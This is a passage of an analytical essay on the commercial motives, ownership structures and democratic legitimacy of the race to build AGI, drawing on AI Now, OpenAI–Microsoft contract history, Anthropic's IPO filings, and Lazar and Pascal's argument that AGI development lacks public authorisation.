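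Finally, AI Now argues that AGI displaces practical expertise. People who build AI, or just use it well, start to count as experts on medicine and schooling. Nurses have had to press for a say in how hospitals use AI in patient care, and parents have fought facial recognition in classrooms. AI Now also cites a claim in *Nature* that an automated laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists then criticised the paper for missing systematic errors. This is a good example of people trusting a technology without knowing enough about the field, though the chemists did get a hearing. *Nurses Sound Alarm as ‘Uber for Nursing’ Apps Push to Deregulate Healthcare* (2026) summarises a later AI Now report, which warns that gig-work companies are lobbying American states to rewrite staffing rules and that nurses could lose pay, protections and control over their shifts.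 These companies don't need AGI to do that. The evidence shows practitioners losing power to technology firms, and AI Now infers that AGI will make them lose more.

The documented parts of this argument are mostly about large technology companies, while its claims about AGI are mostly inferred. A reader could therefore accept AI Now's complaint about corporate power without believing that the goal of AGI is to blame. AI Now's report also said that no profit-making uses of large-scale AI existed or were on the horizon. Anthropic's accounts show that this claim is out of date, but AI Now says that its worry about power holds "whether or not the technology even works well".

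### The $100 billion definition

The best-known evidence about motive is a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause would have prevented an investor from commercializing the most powerful system. But both companies needed a way to tell when AGI had been achieved, and OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", would have given a court little guidance.

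In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported on a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The AI Now Institute cites this as an example of "straightforwardly commercial logic".

The figure was a condition in a licence, and there's no sign that OpenAI's researchers were aiming at it. It is absurd as a definition of intelligence, but Microsoft had good reason to want a condition that OpenAI couldn't meet early by claiming on thin evidence to have achieved AGI. The contract still reveals something about motive, because profit and mission conflicted and the two companies agreed in advance to put profit first. The safeguard would take effect only when the technology could repay those investors in full.

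Later agreements weakened the safeguard. The Decoder had already relayed a report in The Information, citing a source, that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The same agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models and products to 2032, including models built after AGI, so the panel's verdict would mainly affect Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that the revenue payments would run through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause is defunct.

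The $100 billion definition of AGI that some critics still quote no longer seems to have any effect. Its disappearance may matter more than its wording did, because under the terms OpenAI and Microsoft have announced, achieving AGI would no longer end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology.

### How OpenAI changed its structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a company under the non-profit's control, in which investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money and the non-profit would receive anything beyond that. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine imagined a happy ending in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, the board gives investors "their capped return" and parts ways with them, and the company goes back to benefiting humanity.

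In late 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a public purpose against returns to shareholders. The non-profit would have lost control of the company. Former employees and academics objected in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, which asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. OpenAI had put a charity in charge of AGI because investors might be tempted to put profit first, and the signatories saw no reason to think that temptation had weakened.

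OpenAI gave way on control, and when it completed its restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's board. But OpenAI removed the cap on investors' profits. The Foundation received about 26% of the company, and Microsoft's stake of about 27% was then worth roughly $135 billion.

Whether the public lost by this exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. If AGI produced almost unlimited profits, the old arrangement would have sent most of them to the non-profit, while the new one sends about a quarter. OpenAI's mission is about this case, and here it gave up the non-profit's larger share. If profits are large but never exceed the old caps on investors' returns, a quarter of the shares is worth more than a claim on the excess. The public does not choose how the Foundation spends its money in either case.

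The sums have since grown. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion as the company prepares to sell shares to the public. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon has invested $50 billion for a stake of roughly 5%.

### What Anthropic's filings disclose

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filings, including the S-1 that American companies submit before selling shares, give the most detailed picture so far of who gains from a frontier AI company and who controls it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, count $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz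 puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Commitments this large give the company a strong reason to keep selling more capable models, whatever its founders' motives were.

Much of this money will go to companies that were already rich in chips and data centres, several of which also own part of Anthropic. The clearest case is the chipmaker Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes Broadcom's offer to finance the rent on that equipment with notes whose interest compounds at 9%. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares on 20 November, so it can profit as supplier, lender and owner. Google bought about $10 billion of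 shares.

OpenAI and Microsoft depend on each other in a similar way. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and filings suggest that around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). This supports AI Now's point that the race rewards firms with computing power, and fits the broader claim by Data & Society (2026) that the push for AI concentrates money and power in technology companies that already had plenty of both. But AI Now underestimated how far newcomers could rise, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a giant when the race began.

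Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything and no right to profits, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic warns buyers of ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. If most of the co-founders can't agree, their share follows the public shareholders' split. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. In October, its members were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

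Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against "the long-term benefit of humanity" (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Each held about 240 million shares, worth about $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, and would keep about $4 billion of that. Anthropic has put about another 5% of the company, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into a Public Benefit Fund.

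The companies' best reply to the claim about motive is that people who mainly wanted money would not pledge to give away most of it, and that directors who are protected from shareholders can turn down profit for the sake of safety. But this protection works by giving power to seven founders and a handful of trustees, which leaves ordinary shareholders with little say and the public with none. The more firmly a company protects its mission this way, the more it concentrates control, so the founders' generosity does little to answer critics whose complaint is about control.

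The founders might answer that they have less freedom than the voting rules suggest. According to Mowshowitz, their core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and they claim Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If each rival believes the same about itself, the few people who hold the votes all feel unable to choose differently. Critics of narrow control could reasonably see this as another reason to give people outside the race a say.

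### Costs for people outside the companies

A product can benefit its users and still burden people who never chose it. Electricity is the most disputed example. If a utility builds a power line for a data centre and recovers the money through everyone's rates, households pay for a line they don't use. An opinion article on Common Dreams argues that state regulators are making ordinary customers fund discounted rates for data centres. The Climate and Community Institute says the federal government is being lenient with fossil-fuel plants and backup generators that serve data centres.

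A large new customer can also lower other people's bills if it pays its full share of the grid's fixed costs. The outcome depends on the contract each utility signs and the regulator who approves it. *Too Big to Fail* reports that data centres used 4.59% of US energy, double their share in 2018, and that Goldman Sachs expected their demand for power to grow by 160% by 2030. Those figures show how much is at stake, but a critic needs the electricity rates to show that other customers are subsidising data centres.

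The case of memory chips is simpler, because no regulator divides the cost. When data centres buy much of the supply, phones and computers become more expensive, even for people who never use a chatbot. These costs come from the scale of AI spending, so people would bear them even if the companies did not call their goal AGI.

AI Now lists financial support for friendly politicians among the ways the AI industry keeps power. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Because the industry has funded both sides of the argument over regulation, its spending is hard to treat as the pursuit of a single goal. Even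 so, AI companies and their investors are helping to choose which candidates voters hear from.

### What users gain

More than a billion people now use AI, many of them for free, which is hard to reconcile with the AI Now Institute's statement that companies capture AI's benefits while workers and everyone else miss out. The chapter containing that statement also calls it "indisputable" that AI could help cancer research, so the statement is too strong even by AI Now's own account.

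The benefit of free services is hard to measure because they have no price. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would need to go without generative AI for a month. The average answer was about $98, which implied a benefit of $97 billion for American users in 2024. This estimate is much better evidence of benefit than download counts, but it measures only what users think they gain and leaves out higher bills and any effect on wages and jobs. It also covers only the chatbots of 2024, which people might have valued just as much if no company had aimed to build AGI.

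Companies can use a free product to make people dependent before raising the price. AI Now points to cloud companies that automatically added AI features to office software and then charged more for it. But chatbots are easier to leave than office software. Cory Doctorow, a writer who is deeply sceptical of the AI companies, asked makers of AI gadgets what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices. They all said they could switch with a click of the mouse (Doctorow 2026, *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*). He adds that Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are only about four months behind the leading American models.

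If Doctorow is right, competition will push much of the value towards customers, whatever the companies intend. That would challenge critics who say the gains will go to the model makers' shareholders. It is less of a challenge to AI Now, which thinks the owners of cloud services and data centres will do well even if AI disappoints. Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers fit that prediction. Open weights also spread the gains more than they spread control, since people who download a model can change it but had no part in the decision to build it.

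Doctorow goes further and argues that the business may never make money, and that claims of profit depend on a special definition of the word. Anthropic's third quarter partly supports this. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11%, but Fortune reported that a filing on 2 November showed an operating loss of $567 million under standard accounting rules. However, Anthropic had made an operating profit in the previous quarter, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion. A company that lost money on every use, as Doctorow says these companies do, could not easily have produced those results.

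### Whether warnings of danger are a sales pitch

AI companies often warn that their products could be catastrophically dangerous, and some critics think these warnings help the companies commercially. The AI Now Institute argues that people who fear human extinction from AI have "done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. On this view, calling a system dangerously powerful advertises its power, which attracts investment and users and encourages governments to treat AI as an arms race that the United States must win. It also pushes debate towards whether to speed up or slow down AI development, leaving less room for questions about what AI does to society.

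Doctorow calls such warnings about superintelligence "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats the boosters' claims and adds that they are bad. But he suggests the companies have a different reason to like the warnings, which is that they might persuade the government to let the companies stop competing with one another and to protect them from China. Customers can switch so easily, he argues, that each company must keep spending on a better model or lose its business. The companies would all be better off if they agreed to stop, but antitrust law forbids it, and Chinese rivals would carry on regardless.

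AI Now thinks warnings speed the industry up, while Doctorow thinks they could help companies slow down together. Both effects are possible, but evidence for one doesn't support the other.

Anthropic's filing offers a partial test, because if warnings of danger attract investors, a company should stress the danger when it is selling shares. Lichtenberg finds a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing, though companies have to disclose serious risks to investors anyway. Mowshowitz, who is very worried about such risks, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. This counts against AI Now's claim that warnings attract investment, but not against Doctorow's claim, because he says the warnings are aimed at the government.

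The warnings also come from people who don't own AI companies, including the 42 mathematicians who wrote to the president of the Royal Society and most of the academic researchers who have called for a slowdown. AI Now could reply that these people still help the industry unintentionally. They may, but a warning that helps a company can still be true. A drug maker gains when doctors warn about the disease its drug treats, but that gain isn't evidence about whether the disease is real.

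A company's behaviour is better evidence of its sincerity than its statements, though behaviour can also be ambiguous. Anthropic says it won't slow frontier development on its own and that any slowdown has to cover the whole industry. A company that sincerely feared the technology might say this, since stopping alone would only let a less careful developer take the lead, and a company that wanted Doctorow's truce would say the same. The two would differ over the details of the rules. One seeking protection would favour rules that keep newcomers out and leave its own plans alone, while one that was really afraid should accept limits that an outside body could enforce against its own next model. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 is hard to judge by that standard because it leaves those details open.

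## Whether building AGI needs the public's approval

Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, object that a few companies are deciding by themselves that AGI should exist. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. Harvard's Ash Center published a lightly revised version as *AGI and Democracy*. Its cover date of March 2023 must be wrong, because the text refers to 2023 as a finished year.

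### The argument in five steps

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI would reshape everyone's life, because it could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention.
2. Its arrival is a choice, since people have slowed or stopped other technologies.
3. In a democracy, choices of this size belong to the people, who govern as equals, at least through representatives.
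4. At present, a few people at a few companies are making this choice.
5. The companies' pursuit of AGI therefore lacks democratic authorisation.

The argument leaves open whether the companies should carry on developing AGI unless the public says no, or wait until it says yes. Lazar and Pascal ask for a "democratic greenlight", which suggests waiting. Most of their opponents think companies should be free to carry on.

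The first premise is open to doubt. Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to change slowly even if AI improves quickly, which would give the public many later chances to decide how hospitals or schools use it. The companies can't easily make this argument, because they are promising a transformation. In Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres compares them to an amateur chemist working in an apartment block. If the chemist thinks the building might blow up, the neighbours can object even if they don't believe it will. That is a fair complaint about how the companies behave, but if the chemist is wrong about the danger, nobody has been put at risk.

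### Input and control

AI companies sometimes ask the public for advice. Lazar and Pascal welcome this but distinguish democratic input from democratic control. A railway company that lets villagers choose the colour of their station is taking their input, but the villagers have control only if they can also move the line or refuse it.

Programmable Mutter's *There's a model for democratizing AI* recounts that OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for designing a democratic process to decide what rules AI systems should follow. Anthropic ran an exercise in which members of the public wrote principles for a model. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) points out that the public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility than Anthropic's own. Abiri thinks this makes matters worse, because Anthropic knew the public would choose differently and kept writing the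 principles itself. Publishing the principles makes the company more transparent but gives nobody else any authority over them.

Lazar and Pascal expect companies to reject advice that would cost them money. The public interest will sometimes conflict with investors' returns, for instance over which data to train on, and they think investors with tens of billions of dollars at stake will set the agenda whatever a company's legal structure. They cite OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and investors.

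Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman describes a similar failure at Google. Google appointed an outside ethics board of nine people, who had no legal power to block a technology. Critics objected to one member, the conservative head of the Heritage Foundation, and the board collapsed within a week. According to Suleyman, Google's parent company then backed away from a separate plan to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. This supports Lazar and Pascal, because it shows that a company can abandon such arrangements when they become awkward. But the board's collapse is also uncomfortable for their side, because people refused to share influence with someone whose views offended them, and real public control would give influence to many such people.

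In 2016, Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was working out how "wide swaths of the world" could elect representatives to a governance board, which would have gone further than asking for public input. Torres, in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), points out that no such board exists and calls the promise a lie. Outsiders can't tell, however, whether it was a lie or an honest plan that OpenAI later dropped. An elected board with real powers would still have addressed much of Lazar and Pascal's complaint.

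### Whether AGI is still a choice

If AGI is coming whatever anyone decides, the second premise is false. OpenAI said in a 2023 statement, quoted in *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*, that AGI's upside is so great that stopping it forever is neither possible nor desirable. A great upside is a good reason to think stopping AGI is undesirable, but a weaker reason to think it is impossible. And a society that couldn't stop AGI forever might still delay it long enough to hold a vote.

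James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, worries that once people accept that AGI is inevitable, they "stop asking whether it should be built" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*). *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds that AI chief executives' essays present AGI as historically and morally inevitable and make their admissions of risk part of an optimistic story. The claim that AGI is inevitable may still be true even if it serves the companies' interests, as may their warnings of danger.

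The more serious reason for thinking there is no choice is rivalry, above all with China. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a 2023 R Street Institute study, Adam Thierer argues that no major power will give up AI capabilities while its adversaries pursue them, so bans and pauses are largely futile. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to "arm democracies with AI" against autocracies. The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel, quoted in Mind Matters (2023), compares this logic to that of a nuclear arms race, in which it is better for "us" to have the weapon than "them".

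Whether two rival countries can stop racing to build AGI depends on what each wants most. Suppose each would most like to build AGI alone. Its second choice is that neither builds it, its third is that both do, and its last is to stop while the other carries on. Each country then does better by building, whatever the other does, and both end up with their third choice. Now suppose each would most like neither to build AGI and is racing only because it fears being left behind. Each will then hold back as long as it can check that the other is holding back too. The first pair needs an agreement with penalties, while the second may need little more than inspections. A government that expects AGI to bring lasting dominance will behave like the first pair, one that doubts anyone could control AGI will behave more like the second, and AI companies encourage both beliefs.

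Ben Rhodes, a former White House official, thinks everyone involved is passing responsibility to someone else. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (2026), he writes that the companies say only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both say they can't stop because of China. In *How to really democratize AI*, the philosopher Annette Zimmermann worries that this fatalism is self-fulfilling, because a passive public leaves power with those who already have it. The AI Now Institute adds that talk of an arms race makes any restraint on companies look unpatriotic.

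If Doctorow is right that Chinese models are about four months behind, the United States would gain little time by stopping without an agreement. But rivalry with China doesn't give a company the authority to enter an arms race, a decision that a democracy would normally expect its elected representatives to make. Companies that cite China as the reason to build AGI can make that case to Congress, which may well accept it.

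### Whether inventors need permission

Few inventors have asked the public for approval. Thierer, who has spent more than three decades opposing controls on technology, calls the freedom to create without that approval "permissionless innovation". In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls a "mother, may I" approach. He argues from liberty, but defenders of his approach also stress how little regulators can foresee. The Washington Examiner, arguing against licences for AI, says that no lawmaker thirty years ago expected the internet to support so many small businesses. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that Thierer would limit government to enforcing existing laws and encouraging industry to regulate itself.

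Some defenders of innovation attribute their opponents' views to temperament. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) says that calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence come from an aversion to the risk and disruption of market capitalism. He may be right about the motive, but voters are entitled to dislike disruption.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, is a more challenging opponent because he takes superintelligence seriously. In an interview that Wiblin summarises, he puts the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80–90% but still wants governments to wait until the problem is clearer before they regulate. He argues that early rules are hard to undo and could cause the outcomes they were supposed to prevent. He opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, but supports its successor, SB 53. Waiting is sensible only if the first clear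 signs of trouble appear while there is still time to correct mistakes.

In a draft book chapter, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI*, Thierer says that precautionary restraint is easiest to justify when harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. He therefore agrees with Lazar and Pascal that some inventions justify restraint in advance, but disagrees with them about whether AGI is one. He also thinks that critics exaggerate and that people predict technology badly.

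Supporters of public approval also have to answer a practical objection. Democracies license acts, such as opening a reactor or selling a drug, rather than ambitions. A laboratory that needed approval to pursue AGI could say that it was only improving its current model. *Radical Optionality* similarly objects that the precautionary principle offers little guidance on what to regulate. Approval would have to apply to something an inspector can check, such as a training run above a certain size.

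Amodei has moved some way towards this kind of approval. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Wants the Government To Decide Which AI Models Reach the Market* (2026) reports that he has proposed giving regulators more power over frontier models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes Amodei's plan for a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. If both proposals became law, companies would need permission for more of what they do, but nobody would have asked the public whether it wants AGI.

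### Cloning, nuclear weapons, printing and the internet

Lazar and Pascal give human cloning as an example of a technology that people chose not to develop. In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned the cloning of people, and nobody has shown that they have done it. The example refutes the claim that people always build whatever they can. But cloning was easy to give up. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 attempts, a failure rate that no parent would accept. Armies and large companies also had little use for human clones. Voters had less influence than the example suggests, since the US Congress debated a ban for years without passing one. Samuel also cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, but there scientists rather than voters set the rules for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms.

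Franklin Roosevelt, an elected president, authorised the Manhattan Project in secret, without the public's approval, and most members of Congress didn't know what they were paying for. The project began out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for that reason. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan. A project that starts because of a race can continue after the race is over, which is a reason to check claims about rivals more than once.

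Governments have kept the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, partly through treaties. This was easier because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and can be tracked. Inspectors could also count the huge numbers of chips needed to train a frontier model, but anyone with access to the finished model's files can copy them. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, recall that American parents in the 1950s could buy their children a toy laboratory containing real uranium, but that this gave the public no say over atomic energy, just as wide access to AI gives it no say over AI.

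Printing is the best precedent for Thierer's argument. Johannes Gutenberg did not ask anyone's permission in the 1450s, and the damage came from rulers who later required printers to have licences and used this power to suppress religious and political dissent. But those rulers were not accountable to voters, so the example is better evidence of how censors use a veto than of how a public would. Printing also spread through hundreds of separate workshops, and no single decision committed a society to it.

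The US Defense Department paid for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. *The Compulsory Imaginary* cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato's argument that public investment largely produced the internet, satellite navigation and the early research behind today's AI, while private firms took nearly all the commercial benefit. Entrepreneurs then built shops, encyclopaedias and social networks on the internet without asking anyone. Much of this went well, but the harms of social media became clear only after billions of people had joined, and by then the harms were hard to undo.

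The cases differ mainly in whether people who want no part in a technology can avoid it, and whether a society can change its mind. A reader could ignore a bad book or write a better one, but nobody can opt out of a nuclear war. Social media lies somewhere in between, because a person can close an account but still has to live with its effect on elections. Cloning doesn't fit this pattern, since a cloned child would affect few strangers, and people banned cloning mostly for the child's sake or because they found it repugnant. The ban shows that a society can stop a technology, but not when inventors should need permission.

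AGI, as its makers describe it, is close to nuclear weapons on both counts, but the products people encounter on the way to it look more like printing. People who imagine AGI as a better chatbot will therefore see a demand for public approval as censorship, while those who imagine it as a new kind of power will see approval as plainly necessary.

### What voters would need to know

Another objection to the third premise is that the public doesn't understand AI. Samuel replies that voters don't need to write technical standards to say whether some kinds of AI should exist at all, or whether government should enforce safety rules before a disaster or punish companies after one. Zimmermann concedes that democracies are slow, vulnerable to misinformation, and sometimes dismissive of experts, but she thinks control by corporate boards is worse. She also thinks journalists and activists can give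 citizens enough information to judge.

Direction and detail are harder to separate than Samuel's answer suggests. A voter who would accept AGI at a one in a thousand risk of catastrophe might reject it at one in ten, and experts disagree by at least that much. The public can't avoid the technical dispute, but neither can a chief executive, who has no better way to settle it and has a financial stake in the answer. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises a more positive argument from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, that people who think in different ways can make better decisions by deliberating together than even very capable experts can alone. If she's right, public ignorance is a reason to organise deliberation well.

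Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, rejects wider participation in AI. He argues that it overlaps with existing institutions, uses up resources in ways that create injustice, can overlook moral problems or add new ones, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt it. He also denies that it meets any need for legitimacy. One way to understand this is that governments need legitimacy because they can force people to obey, whereas a company that trains a model forces nobody. He wants instead to make the executive and administrative parts of government more democratic.

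Most of these objections apply to proposals for the public to take part at every stage from design to deployment. A single decision by a legislature requires far fewer resources and uses an existing institution. The objection about legitimacy is harder for Lazar and Pascal to answer, because it implies that a company may set its own goals until it coerces someone. They could reply that people have little choice about living in an economy that AGI has reorganised. But people have little choice about many changes that markets bring, so this reply works only if AGI's effects are far larger. The third premise therefore depends on the first. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to eight common arguments against democratising AI, though they accept that doing so may have real drawbacks.

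### Whether the public has already agreed

The fourth premise is that companies are making the choice, but more than a billion people have chosen to use their products. Some defenders treat this as consent. Samuel replies that consent must be informed and free, while many users know little about AI's downsides and some use it only because they fear falling behind at work. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, describes the same fear. But Samuel's standard would also rule out consent in many ordinary agreements, since people take jobs and sign mortgages under pressure and with poor information, and we usually hold that they agreed.

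Samuel's other reply, that a person can agree to use a chatbot without agreeing to AGI, is better. The Prindle Institute, writing about AI assistants, explains that consent has a scope, so someone who lends a car for an errand hasn't authorised every journey. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, similarly argues that people using screens choose freely, but among options that somebody else has selected. Even users who did consent to AGI could consent only for themselves. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical world in which AGI may deal only with people who agree to it. Companies build closed "AGI facilities" that only volunteers may enter, and the machines inside run businesses by giving instructions to human employees, who carry them out in the outside world. Everyone who meets the AGI has consented,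 but it still changes the economy for everyone else.

People's use of AI is relevant to whether the public wants it. Masley, a fervent supporter of liberal democracy, objects when campaigners say that nobody is asking for AI, since about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily. He suspects that the slogan excludes those people from the debate. The same criticism could also be made of Torres, who wrote "We don't want it" on behalf of a public that includes so many users.

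The objection that elected governments already permit AGI is harder to dismiss. Lazar and Pascal accept that people can govern through representatives, and in a free country companies may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. The US government has gone further and offered federal land for data centres. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, complains that the accord makes self-regulation state policy, since it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to punish anyone.

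An elected president's signature gives the companies some public authorisation, but it is weak because the accord did not put the goal of AGI to Congress or to voters. *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) warns that the people building AI are deciding how government will treat them, and approval means less when the company seeking it helped to write the terms. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (Londono, 2026) observes that members of the new Congress want tougher rules than the administration does, and that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto. If a veto blocks limits that most of Congress wants, the companies will carry on because the law allows it by default.

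### How safe AGI could end self-government

Lazar and Pascal also make an argument that would apply even if the public approved of AGI and the machines did exactly as people told them. If AGI is better than most people at all cognitive tasks, it will probably be better at designing, applying and enforcing rules. Clubs, schools and government agencies will then have good reason to let it do that work.

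A town council might let an AGI plan the bus routes and, when the buses improve, ask it to draft the transport budget. A few years later, with problems arriving faster than councillors can read about them, the council might ask it which ones to deal with first. Councillors could still reject its advice, but they would rarely do so, because rejecting it had usually turned out badly. The townspeople would no longer decide the town's goals, even though every step was reasonable and nobody had seized power.

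Human supervision may not prevent this. Lazar and Pascal cite decades of research on automation, including a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. When a machine does the routine work, its human operator gets out of practice and stops paying close attention. The machine then hands over control at the hardest moments, when the operator most needs to be skilled. A voter who supervised an AGI government would be in the same position. Lazar and Pascal don't think that using some AGIs to control others would help. They want people to exercise control in practice, through democratic institutions that people run.

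Amodei hopes for the opposite. In a passage that *One Person, One Bot* (2025) quotes, he says AI could help make liberal democracy the form of government "that the whole world wants to adopt", though people will have to fight for it. Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali later suggested a compromise, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026). They would keep language models away from formal democratic decisions but use them to help citizens find information, organise and hold leaders to account. The paper is cautious about the evidence, which so far comes from carefully designed settings. The compromise also depends on officials resisting a tool that would make their work easier, which Lazar and Pascal predict they won't do.

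The prediction is the weakest part of their argument. They point out that people already defer to flawed computer systems, but following a route planner is very different from letting a machine set national priorities. Democracies also delegate many decisions and still govern themselves. Central banks set interest rates, for example, but legislatures can change their mandates or replace their governors. Delegation becomes dangerous when people no longer understand a decision well enough to reverse it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* connects this danger to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that political power is legitimate only if citizens can accept the reasons for it. Citizens can't accept reasons they don't understand, even when the results are good.

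Some people would still prefer good results to making the decision themselves. 112.ua's *AI Could Destroy Humanity* illustrates the opposing view with a story from the Talmud, retold from a Vox essay. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his fellow sages about a point of law and performs miracles to prove that God agrees with him. In the Talmud, a voice from heaven then confirms it, but Rabbi Joshua replies that the law is not in heaven, and the majority's ruling stands. The sages might have reached a better answer by following the voice, but they would no longer have been making the decision.

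Masley fears that voters could also lose influence without handing any decisions to machines. Governments now have to take notice of ordinary people partly because they need those people's work. If machines did the work instead, powerful people would have less reason to respect voters.

### Two difficult votes

A majority vote does not measure how much people care about the outcome, so it can approve a project whose losses exceed its gains. Suppose a country holds a fair referendum and 51% vote to build AGI, most of them only mildly in favour, while the 49% who lose are horrified. In a group of 100 people, if each of the 51 would gain the equivalent of $100 and each of the 49 would lose the equivalent of $1,000, the vote would bring gains of $5,100 and losses of $49,000.

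Democracies let majorities overrule minorities because the losers can usually try to win the next election and repeal the law. If AGI can't be undone, they may not get that chance, which is a reason to require more than a bare majority, as many countries do for constitutional changes. And if Lazar and Pascal are right that AGI would end self-government, even a large majority might not be enough, for the same reason that a majority can't legitimately vote to abolish elections. Their demand for public approval would then conflict with their fear for democracy, because the public would be agreeing to give up its power to make such decisions.

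A higher threshold could also harm people. Some of the 51% may be ill and hoping AGI will find a cure, and they care as intensely as anyone. Masley warns against letting other people vote on what a minority may do. He gives the example of a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim. If residents vote on every building, the Muslims will probably never get a mosque, even though it wouldn't harm the Catholics. Masley would protect the users of unpopular chatbots for the same reason. But he accepts that the public should have a say over extreme risks, just as it has a say over whether the neighbours may own nuclear weapons. His argument for protecting minorities therefore applies to AGI only if AGI mostly affects the people who choose it.

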